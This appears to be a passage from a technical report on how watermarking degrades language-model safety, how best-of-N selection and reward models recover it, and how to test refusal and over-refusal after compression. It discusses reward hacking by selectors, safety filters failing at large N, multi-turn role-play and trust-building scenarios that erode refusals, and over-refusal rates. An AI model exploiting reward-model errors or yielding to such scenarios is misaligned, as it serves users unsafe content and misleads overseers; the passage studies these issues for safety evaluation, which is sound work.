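The damage also depends on the sampling temperature. Verma and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and found appreciable damage only above 0.6. Many products run at 0.7 or 0.8, where the damage should be smaller than at 1.0.

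Watermarking also affected larger models. With KGW, Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious, while Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers with either watermark. Mistral-Small-24B also became much less truthful, but the other two stayed close to their original truthfulness scores. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models tended to be safer with KGW and less safe with Gumbel. A team therefore can't use a model's size, or results on another model, to predict which way a watermark will shift its behaviour.

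### Two rules for picking an answer

Picking the best of several answers reduces harm only if the rule tends to prefer safe answers. Suppose each answer to a harmful request has a chance u of being unsafe, and the software draws two. Let w be the chance that the rule picks the unsafe answer when exactly one of the two is unsafe. The user then receives an unsafe answer with probability

u² + 2u(1 − u)w

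If u is 0.1 and the rule ignores safety, w is 0.5 and the probability of an unsafe answer remains 0.1, so drawing a second sample does not improve safety. A rule that picks the unsafe answer one time in five reduces the probability to 0.046, while one that picks it four times in five raises it to 0.154, which is less safe than drawing a single answer.

For the perplexity rule, w could plausibly be above or below 0.5, because a harmful answer can be as fluent as a refusal. When Verma and colleagues returned the answer with the lowest perplexity, the number of unsafe answers did not fall consistently. With the Gumbel watermark, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B still gave more unsafe answers than they had without a watermark. Phi-3-Mini, and Qwen2-7B with KGW, gave fewer, but they also refused more harmless requests. Choosing by perplexity did not improve truthfulness over returning a single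 watermarked answer.

Returning the answer with the highest reward worked much better. The reward model, ArmoRM, was among the ten best on a public leaderboard at the time. With two or four samples, all four models gave fewer unsafe answers, including on malware, illegal activity and economic harm, where watermarking had done some of the worst damage. Over-refusals fell too. With four samples, every model was about as truthful as it had been without a watermark, or more so. The three larger models also recovered with four samples, and most categories of harm returned to their original level.

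The watermark remained about as easy to detect. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, choosing the better of two answers raised the share of Gumbel-watermarked texts that the detector missed from 2.5% to 3.3%. The share for KGW stayed at about 6.5%. The detector wrongly flagged 5.9% of unwatermarked texts in every case.

### Is the damage only a matter of worse writing?

Watermarking pushes a model away from its most probable words, so its answers may become less fluent, which could explain the worse behaviour. Verma and colleagues tested this with the perplexity rule. If higher perplexity explained the damage, choosing the most predictable of several watermarked answers should have repaired some of it. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, this didn't raise the average reward with KGW. With Gumbel, it raised the reward slightly, but drawing more samples brought no further gain. Qwen2.5-14B's reward rose modestly before levelling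 off. They conclude that the damage comes from watermarking itself and not merely from the higher perplexity.

The result makes perplexity an unlikely explanation for most of the damage, but choosing the lowest-perplexity answer isn't a strict control. The most predictable of four watermarked answers may still be less predictable than an unwatermarked one. Perplexity also misses some kinds of bad writing. In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation Due to LLM Watermarking*, Singh and Zou (2024) found, using an LLM judge, that watermarking made responses less coherent and less deep. Choosing the lowest perplexity might not restore coherence or depth. A stricter test would match watermarked and unwatermarked answers on both perplexity and coherence, then compare how many in each group were unsafe.

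Some of the answers labeled unsafe may also be less useful than the label suggests. Without a watermark, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused a request for a tutorial on hacking a government database. With the KGW watermark, it no longer refused, but it produced a vague sentence about what such a tutorial would cover and didn't explain how to hack anything.

### The expected gain from choosing the best

Verma and colleagues also ask how many samples a developer needs to make up for the reward lost to watermarking. Suppose the rewards of the watermarked answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For two independent answers with rewards R₁ and R₂, the higher reward is

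max(R₁, R₂) = (R₁ + R₂)/2 + |R₁ − R₂|/2

The first term averages μ. The difference R₁ − R₂ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2. Its average absolute value is its standard deviation times √(2/π), or 2σ/√π. Half of that is σ/√π, so choosing the better of two answers raises the expected reward by about 0.564σ.

For N answers, the gain is σ · m(N), where

m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

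Any of the N answers could be the best. φ(x) is the probability density of a given answer's reward at x standard deviations from the mean, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that all the others score lower. For four answers, the integral is about 1.029. As a check, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 0.563 for two answers and 1.039 for four, both within about 1% of the exact values.

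Let ε be the amount by which watermarking lowers the average reward. Choosing the best of N samples restores the original average if ε is no greater than m(N) · σ. Two samples can offset a loss of up to 0.564 standard deviations, and four can offset up to 1.029. If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, these limits are 1.13 and 2.06 points. Offsetting a loss of 1.5 points would take at least three samples.

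Here, σ is the spread among answers to the same prompt. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, σ is small and extra samples add little. With the original Gumbel watermark and a fixed key, all the answers are identical, so σ is zero. Lower temperatures also make a model's answers more alike, which reduces both the gain from extra samples and the damage.

This calculation also helps explain why perplexity did so badly. Suppose we choose answers by another score, which has correlation ρ with reward among the answers to one prompt. If the two are jointly normal, the expected gain in reward is ρσ · m(N). A correlation of zero gives no gain however large N is, which matches the result for KGW. A steady correlation of 0.2 would give a gain of 0.11σ with two samples and 0.21σ with four, and the gain would keep rising with more. With Gumbel the gain levelled off, so the correlation was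 probably not steady. Low perplexity may help rule out badly garbled answers without distinguishing good from bad among the rest. That would fit the earlier finding that text improves with probability only up to a point.

Choosing the better of two answers can restore a watermarked model's average reward without removing the harm done by the watermark. The original model in this comparison gave one answer per prompt. If it also chose the better of two, its expected reward would rise by 0.564σ as well, assuming a similar spread, and the gap of ε would return. The watermarked model has in effect made up the gap by using extra computing. Its average reward can also recover while some behaviours remain worse, since more helpful answers to harmless requests can offset unsafe answers elsewhere.

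### Testing the paper's bound

Instead of the exact gain, Verma and colleagues use a lower bound that they credit to earlier work by Kamath (2015):

gain ≥ σ · √(ln N) / √(π ln 2)

At N = 2, the ln 2 terms cancel and the bound equals the exact gain, σ/√π. At N = 4, the bound is √(2/π) · σ, or 0.798σ, about 22% below the true value of 1.029σ. The difference grows as N increases. The exact values below for 50 or more draws come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014). All figures are in standard deviations.

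| N | Exact gain | Lower bound | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.177 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.798 | 1.665 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.34 | 2.80 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 1.69 | 3.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.52 | 5.26 |

Verma and colleagues also claim that the bound is tight, meaning that the true gain approaches it as N grows, but this is wrong. DasGupta and colleagues explain that the expected maximum grows in proportion to √(2 ln N), and Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*, prove lower bounds that reach this rate in the limit. The ratio of Verma and colleagues' bound to the true gain falls towards 1/√(2π ln 2), or about 0.48, so for very large N the bound is less than half of the true gain.

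The formula √(2 ln N) isn't a good practical estimate either. It gives 2.80 for 50 samples, when the true value is 2.25, and more than twice the true value for two samples. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it unless N is enormous. The exact values are better for a team drawing only a few samples.

The proof is also weak where Verma and colleagues partly justify their lower bound by saying that it mirrors the known upper bounds. The upper bound σ√(2 ln N) holds even for draws that depend on one another, as Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. Four identical answers satisfy it with a gain of zero, far below the supposed lower bound. The lower bound holds only because the draws are independent, which the proof assumes separately.

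These errors don't undermine the case for two to four samples, because a bound that is too low makes the method look weaker than it is. But they could lead a team to generate more samples than it needs. If a watermark lowers the average reward by one standard deviation, the bound gives nine samples when four are enough. If it lowers the reward by two, the bound gives about 6,000 samples and the exact calculation gives 28. Even the exact calculation becomes less trustworthy as N grows, because rewards are only approximately normal and a reward model's score can keep rising after behaviour has stopped improving.

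Verma and colleagues report that the rewards they measured on LLaMA-3.1-8B closely matched their bound, but under their assumptions, independent normal rewards should have exceeded it by 29% at N = 4. The way they estimated σ may explain the discrepancy. A standard deviation calculated across all the prompts would include the differences between easy and hard prompts, which choosing among answers to one prompt can't exploit. Too large a σ would raise the predicted gain and could offset a bound that is too low. The rewards might also have thinner upper tails than a normal distribution, which would make very good answers rarer.

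### When the reward model both selects and scores

Verma and colleagues measured the gain in reward on 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of human preference data published by Anthropic. They used the reward model ArmoRM both to choose the answers and to score them, so the curve was guaranteed to rise. If random numbers from a normal distribution replaced ArmoRM's scores, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers would still raise the average score by 0.564 standard deviations without making the answers any safer.

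The comparison with perplexity has the same flaw. For any set of samples, no selection rule can score higher on reward than picking the sample with the highest reward. Perplexity's lower score shows that the two rules often pick different answers, but not which answers are safer.

GPT-4o-Mini's judgements of safety and truthfulness, which both favoured the reward rule, are much better evidence because neither rule used them to select answers. If the reward model merely gave higher scores to long answers or a confident tone, we would not expect it to reduce unsafe answers and also raise truthfulness scores. The over-refusal results are further evidence, because a reward model that always gave refusals higher scores would have improved safety but made over-refusal worse.

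GPT-4o-Mini may make some of the same mistakes as a reward model. For example, both might accept a fluent falsehood that a human expert would catch. A useful check would be to have people label a few hundred of the selected answers without telling them which rule chose each one.

Verma and colleagues repeated the experiment using a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to choose the answers. Unsafe answers and over-refusals again fell for most of the models, and truthfulness again matched or exceeded its original level with four samples. The one exception was Phi-3-Mini with KGW, which refused harmless requests slightly more often. The recovery therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of ArmoRM. However, the second model replaced ArmoRM in choosing the answers, so this experiment doesn't remove the circularity from the reward curves. That would require choosing the answers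 with one reward model and scoring them with the other.

The test data and ArmoRM's training data also share two sources, BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Verma and colleagues used only the held-out portions, so ArmoRM should not have seen the exact test examples. But it was trained on prompts of the same kind, written and labelled in the same way, and it might do better on these than on requests from a new source. BeaverTails supplies 699 of the 3,819 safety prompts, or about 18%. Reporting results for the other 3,120 separately would show whether the recovery depends on this familiarity.

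## Setting the number of samples in best-of-N selection

Verma and colleagues found that two to four samples per prompt were enough to recover the behaviour lost to watermarking. Drawing 64 or 1,000 samples would raise the expected reward further, but the answers may not keep improving if the reward is a poor match for what the team wants.

### How far selection moves the answers

Best-of-N sampling changes how often users see each kind of answer. Researchers usually measure the change as the KL divergence from the original model, and many papers calculate it with the formula

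KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 0 for one sample, 0.64 for 4, 3.17 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000.

The formula follows from ranking all the model's possible answers by reward and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. The percentile of a single draw is uniform over that range, and the percentile of the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which equals ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

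The derivation assumes that the model practically never gives the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers that have different rewards. Best-of-N returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the true divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69, for any N. The formula gives 3.17 for 64 samples and keeps growing as N increases.

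If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact when N is small and the answers are long and varied. It can be much too high for harmful requests, because a model that gives the same short refusal half the time behaves much like the two-answer model.

Even an exact divergence is a poor guide to safety. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, another model within 0.64 nats of it could give unsafe answers about 26% of the time. Best-of-4 would give them at most 3.9% of the time, because it can return an unsafe answer only if at least one of its four draws is unsafe. With 64 draws, the limit is 47%.

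### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

A reward model's scores contain errors, and a larger set of samples is more likely to include an answer that scores well because of an error. As the number of samples grows, the reward of the selected answer keeps rising while a better judge's score levels off or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them with the gold model. The gain in gold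 score over a single answer fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak comes at about 150 samples, and the gold score returns to its starting level only after about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this form from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

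The fall in quality must come from errors in the proxy with unusually long tails, or from some other fault that matters most among its highest-scoring answers. Ordinary noise in the reward can't explain it, because the expected gain in quality always rises with N when the scores are jointly normal with a fixed positive correlation, as in the earlier calculation.

More preference data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

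σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, drawing more samples no longer raises the limit. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the second term by only 37%.

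The highest measured gold scores followed √(ln M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy trained on clean labels. But ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. A team also can't easily estimate p for a real dataset, so it can't use the bound to choose a suitable N.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that, for any true reward, the average true reward either moves steadily in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. This would make the best N easy to find, but the theorem fails for some true rewards. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its reward-model score lies between the 14th and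 61st percentiles or between the 99.80th and 99.95th, and 0 otherwise. The average value of the selected answer is 0.47 for one sample, 0.04 for 30, 0.47 again for 1,000 and close to zero for 10,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if the true reward has only one peak when plotted against the reward-model score. Real reward models may usually satisfy this condition, but a team shouldn't stop at the first N where the judge's score dips.

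Studies disagree on how many samples give the best answers, because the number depends on the reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which answers got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Khalaf and colleagues found that when the proxy always conflicted with the gold score, it was best not to select at all.

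None of these experiments measured safety. Gao et al., Aouad et al. and Khalaf et al. all used gold models that score general preference. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell as N increased under ordinary best-of-N, but kept rising when the selector was more pessimistic about the reward. The N at which preference or accuracy peaks may be well above or below the N at which unsafe answers start to increase.

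### Selecting less aggressively

Soft best-of-N draws N answers and returns answer i with a probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is the answer's reward. With λ = 1, three answers with rewards of 3, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, which returns the answer with the highest reward, and λ = 0 gives a random choice. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of answers. With about 50 samples or more, a well-chosen λ then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

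*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured safety in models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, soft selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for an under-responsive robot and reduced safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. For an over-responsive robot, violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains were modest, and no single setting was best for both measures under every type of error.

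Regularized best-of-N instead applies a penalty to each answer's reward before choosing one. Ichihara and colleagues tested several penalties on 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One penalises an answer for differing in meaning from the other 127, as measured by numerical representations of the answers. An answer that exploits a quirk of the reward model is likely to be unusual, so this penalty should make such an answer less likely to be chosen.

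The researchers used five reward models for selection and a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, as the judge. These are the results on prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where 50% means that a method did as well as ordinary best-of-N:

| Reward model used to select | Rank correlation with the judge | Win rate of a random answer | Win rate with the similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 62.2% |
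| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 57.1% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 52.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 49.9% |

The penalty helped most when the reward model agreed least with the judge, and it had little to correct with RM-Mistral-7B. Replacing a poor reward model may therefore help more than regularizing it. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that best-of-N depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

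Another penalty uses KL divergence. For a single selected answer y, the divergence from the original model is −ln p(y), so the rule maximises the reward plus β · ln p(y). This favours probable text, as selecting for low perplexity does. In 15 combinations of reward model and dataset, the rule never did better than ordinary best-of-N, and the best β found was always the smallest value tested. Selecting by perplexity had not helped with watermarked answers either.

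A third penalty, on short answers, matched or beat ordinary best-of-N in 14 of the 15 combinations. It needs a separate safety check for harmful requests, because refusals are often much shorter than harmful instructions. Eurus-RM-7B is a general reward model, so even the results on harmlessness prompts don't show how many of the selected answers were safe.

### Why a helpfulness score can select unsafe answers

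On the harmlessness prompts, the judge slightly preferred a random answer to the one that the reward model SHP-Large ranked highest of 128. On the helpfulness prompts, a random answer beat SHP-Large's top-ranked answer only 23.7% of the time. SHP-Large predicts which answer people will find more helpful, and someone who asks how to pick a lock would probably find instructions more helpful than a refusal.

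More samples make this conflict worse. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and the reward model always ranks compliance above refusal, the selector returns a harmful answer whenever any of the N samples is harmful. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one sample, 19% for 4, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. If the reward model always ranks refusal higher, all the samples must be harmful for the selector to return a harmful answer. With 4 samples, that probability is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, so the selector can greatly change how safe the same model looks.

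Adding a separate safety score can change which answer is selected. Suppose the candidate answers to a dangerous question are a refusal, general safety advice and detailed instructions. Their helpfulness rewards are 1, 2 and 4, and a safety model gives them harm scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The instructions have the highest reward, but the refusal would be selected if only the harm score counted. Subtracting five times the harm score from the reward gives 1, 1.5 and −0.5, so the safety advice is selected. Rejecting answers with harm scores above 0.5 and ranking the rest by reward gives the same result.

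*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used a combined score of this kind to select answers to 80 prompts, which a human expert then reviewed. With the paper's own system, 76 of the selected answers were safe and 73 were helpful. With an earlier system, Safe-RLHF, only 49 were safe and 76 were helpful. Combining reward and harm scores therefore doesn't by itself make the selected answers safe. Because the comparison is between two trained systems, it doesn't show how much the harm score improved either one.

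Filtering out unsafe answers can become less reliable as N grows. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies selectors that discard answers a safety model classifies as unsafe and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. The safety model will miss some unsafe answers. If these tend to have very high rewards, a larger N makes the selector more likely to return one.

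In the example with a 5% rate of harmful answers, a filter that catches nine in ten of them reduces the rate to 0.5% per draw. If the reward model still ranks compliance above refusal, the selector returns a harmful answer 2% of the time with 4 samples and 27% of the time with 64. Wachi and colleagues prove a general version. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe answer can get, the selector returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. This can happen however accurate the filter is on average, because the result depends on which of its mistakes have the highest rewards.

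They also show how regularization can limit the damage. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and let C measure how strongly selection concentrates on particular answers, with C = 1 meaning a random choice. The rate of unsafe selected answers can differ from κ by at most

√((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

If κ is 1% and C is 2, the rate can't exceed about 11%, regardless of N. Capping the reward and penalising concentration keep C within a chosen limit. But even a random choice among the remaining answers would be unsafe 1% of the time, and only a better filter or a safer model can reduce that. Regularisation can also do harm if the reward model already ranks safe answers higher, because it makes the selector follow that ranking less closely.

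### The selected answer and the whole set

If each answer to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that 100 independent draws include at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A selector choosing among those 100 could return a harmful answer anywhere from almost never to 63% of the time. Safety measured on the selected answers is therefore a property of the model and the selector together. The measurement doesn't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs them without the selector, or when a product shows users several of the candidates.

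Sampling a model repeatedly can expose harmful answers that a single test misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable token. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

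With this many samples, rare mistakes by the judge also matter. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's figure is much lower, so the judge's error rate probably isn't that high in general, but it may differ between models. A person should check the flagged answers when a request has only one or two.

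The formula also applies to individual prompts. An average rate of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, or that one prompt in 100 always gets one. With 100 draws per prompt, 63% of prompts would have at least one harmful answer in the first case and 1% in the second. Testing many prompts once each can't distinguish these cases. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that tests with three or fewer samples per prompt underestimate the risk in repeated use.

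### Choosing N with a separate judge

A team can compare many values of N using a single set of answers. The judge must not be the reward model or filter used for selection, and the team should first check the judge's labels against human labels.

1. Set the limits before looking at any results. Decide what rate of unsafe answers and what rate of over-refusal would rule out a setting.

2. Collect ordinary requests, harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. Put some of each aside for a final test.

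3. Draw a large pool of answers to each remaining prompt, at the temperature the product will use. The pool should be several times the largest N under consideration. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That is too few to rule out rare failures on a particular prompt, since 50 samples will miss a 1% failure entirely about 61% of the time.

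4. Score every answer with the selector's reward model, and have the separate judge label every answer. Apply any filter exactly as the product will.

5. Calculate the result for each N. With a pool of 256 answers and no filter, sort them by reward. The answer in position k from the bottom is the best of N random answers from the pool with probability C(k − 1, N − 1)/C(256, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weight the judge's labels by these probabilities. Gao and Aouad and their colleagues used an estimator of this kind, which avoids drawing new answers for every N. If there is a filter, draw random groups of N from the pool and run the whole selector on each.

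6. Discard every N that breaks a limit, then choose the smallest one that gives most of the available improvement. If judged quality is 50, 61, 65 and 66 for 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples, and the unsafe rates are 2.0%, 1.2%, 1.6% and 3.1%, a limit of 2% rules out 64. Going from 4 to 16 samples would gain 4 points of quality at four times the cost, with slightly more unsafe answers. HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, can find the N at which a judge's average score peaks, but it doesn't apply a separate safety limit.

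7. Test the chosen N on the prompts set aside, with newly drawn answers. The team has now selected N by the judge's score, so that score is probably a little too favourable on the first set of prompts. Include one sample per prompt as a comparison, and have people read some of the answers where the reward model and the judge disagree most.

8. Report the result with N, the temperature, the reward model and any filter. Repeat the test if any of them changes, or if the model does.

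## Testing behaviour directly

The team with the compressed model can look for lost refusals by sending the same prompts to the original and compressed models. It has to choose the prompts, run both models under the same conditions, label every answer and compare the labels prompt by prompt. A mistake at any of these steps can make an unsafe model look safe or a sound one look damaged.

### Choosing the prompts

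The test needs harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and factual questions with known answers. Five public sets cover most of this:

| Set | Contents | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 plainly harmful requests | How often the model refuses when a user asks openly |
| HarmBench | 410 behaviours that break laws or norms | How often it refuses, with or without a jailbreak |
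| XSTest | 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only look unsafe | Whether it can tell the two apart |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Over-refusal |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | How often it avoids repeating a falsehood |

All five were public by 2024, so developers of newer models may have trained on these prompts or close copies. Many chat models also refuse nearly all of AdvBench's requests. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B each refused 99.0% before compression, so AdvBench can't show which is safer. This matters much less to a team looking for damage, because a large fall in refusals is still easy to see. HarmBench leaves more room to compare models. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 93.1% of AdvBench's requests but only 65.3% of HarmBench's direct requests.

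*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked 56 benchmarks for saturation using 53 models. It counted a benchmark as saturated if the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale. Four benchmarks were saturated, but TruthfulQA and OR-Bench were not. About half of the models date from before October 2024, and some are very small. Weak models lower the median, which makes a benchmark less likely to count as saturated, so TruthfulQA may still do little to separate the best models of 2026.

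Testing with single questions can also produce different results from testing with conversations. Xu and colleagues tested models with multi-turn scenarios in which a user gradually builds trust, changes the subject or sets up a role-play. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its original refusals in these scenarios. Mistral-7B lost none, although it had lost 15.2% of its refusals on the single questions in AdvBench. A team whose users hold long conversations should therefore include multi-turn conversations in its tests.

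Models that act through tools, such as by sending email or running code, need their own tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares three benchmarks for such agents on the same 18 models and reports that a model near the top of one can be near the bottom of another.

### Reporting refusal and over-refusal together

A model that responds to every message with "I can't help with that" refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, but it also refuses every prompt in a set of 200 harmless ones. Pooling the two sets into one accuracy figure hides the unnecessary refusals, because the model still scores 72% (520 correct responses out of 720).

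Subtracting the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests refused) from the refusal rate on harmful requests gives a fairer score than the refusal rate alone. A model that refuses everything gets 0, and so does one that refuses a random 60% of both harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones gets 85 points, but so does one that refuses 100% and 15%. A team may have good reason to prefer one of these two models to the other, so a test report should include both rates.

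Desai and colleagues found a strong trade-off between the two. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. They also tried to predict each model's individual answers, either from one underlying trait or from a separate trait for each benchmark. Separate traits improved the predictions about three times as much for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark as for two refusal benchmarks. This is good evidence that the two rates measure different things. However, the trade-off describes differences between models, and compression can make a single model worse at both, as it did with Yi-9B.

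Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, call the two errors false acceptance and false rejection. They also measure whether a model offers a safe alternative after correctly refusing a request. Two models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in how often they do this, which matters when the person asking is in trouble.

### Fixing the conditions

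Both models must receive the same input. Xu and colleagues format each prompt with the model's own chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. They use no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation), set the temperature to 0 and stop each answer after 256 tokens. At the main settings they checked, repeated runs gave identical outcomes, so they could attribute a changed answer to compression.

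The team should then repeat the test with the product's own settings, as it should after fine-tuning. It should also check that the length limit doesn't cut off important parts of the answers. If the limit is 256 tokens and a model opens with warnings and background, it may not reach the dangerous steps before the cutoff, and a judge who sees the truncated answer may label it a refusal. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering needs a much higher limit.

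Small differences in format can also change factual scores. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study whose prompts included worked examples. On ten benchmarks, the two studies ranked their three shared models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation was only 0.25 on four others, where a free-text answer had to match the reference exactly. Three models are very few for a correlation, but Desai and colleagues suggest that answer format caused the difference, which is plausible because a model that writes "The answer is 7" gets no credit if the scoring program accepts only "7".

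### Labelling the answers

The team first needs a rule for unclear cases. Xu and colleagues told their human annotators to count an answer as compliance if it gave any usable harmful help, even partial help after a warning, and to count everything else as refusal, including nonsense. Counting nonsense as refusal can make a badly damaged model look cautious. Checking a classifier against these human labels won't reveal the problem, because the annotators followed the same rule. A third label for unusable answers would be better.

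Keyword matching, which searches for phrases such as "I cannot", is the easiest way to apply a rule. It counts "I can't condone this, but here are the steps" as a refusal and misses refusals that are worded unexpectedly. Xu and colleagues had to adjust their keyword search for Yi-1.5-9B because the model sometimes wrote "I can not". Keyword counts and an LLM judge differed by as much as 65 points in Kadadekar's study, so keyword matching is suitable only for a first look.

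A safety classifier is a model trained to label requests and responses. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, labels whether a response is a refusal. Llama Guard 3 labels whether it is safe. These labels can differ because a vague, useless answer can be safe without being a refusal. Classifiers can process thousands of answers at low cost, but they may fail on unfamiliar output. For example, models fine-tuned on ARC gave single-letter replies, which Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

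An LLM judge follows written instructions, so a team can change the scoring rule without training anything. Different judges may apply the same rule differently. Kadadekar reports that Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 12B about harmful content accompanied by disclaimers. A judge may also favour answers in its own style. To reduce that risk, Janiak and colleagues used a judge with about ten times as many parameters as the models it scored.

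Human labels are the usual standard for checking the other methods, but people label slowly and don't always agree. Two annotators labelled 200 answers for Xu and colleagues. They agreed on 95% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

### Agreement beyond chance

High agreement can be meaningless when one label is much more common than the other. If people label 95% of a sample as refusals, a judge that calls everything a refusal agrees with them 95% of the time without finding a single harmful answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

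κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same proportion of each label but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the judge that labels everything a refusal, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

These are WildGuard's labels for the 200 answers, compared with the labels the annotators settled on:

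| | People: refusal | People: compliance |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: refusal | 126 | 6 |
| WildGuard: compliance | 6 | 62 |

WildGuard and the annotators agreed on 188 of the 200 answers, so pₒ is 0.94. Both labelled 66% of the answers as refusals and 34% as compliance, so pₑ is 0.66² + 0.34², or 0.551. Kappa is therefore 0.389/0.449, or about 0.866, which Xu and colleagues give as 0.86. Other measurements are similar:

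| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators (Xu and colleagues) | 95.0% | 0.89 |
| WildGuard and agreed human labels (Xu and colleagues) | 94.0% | 0.86 |
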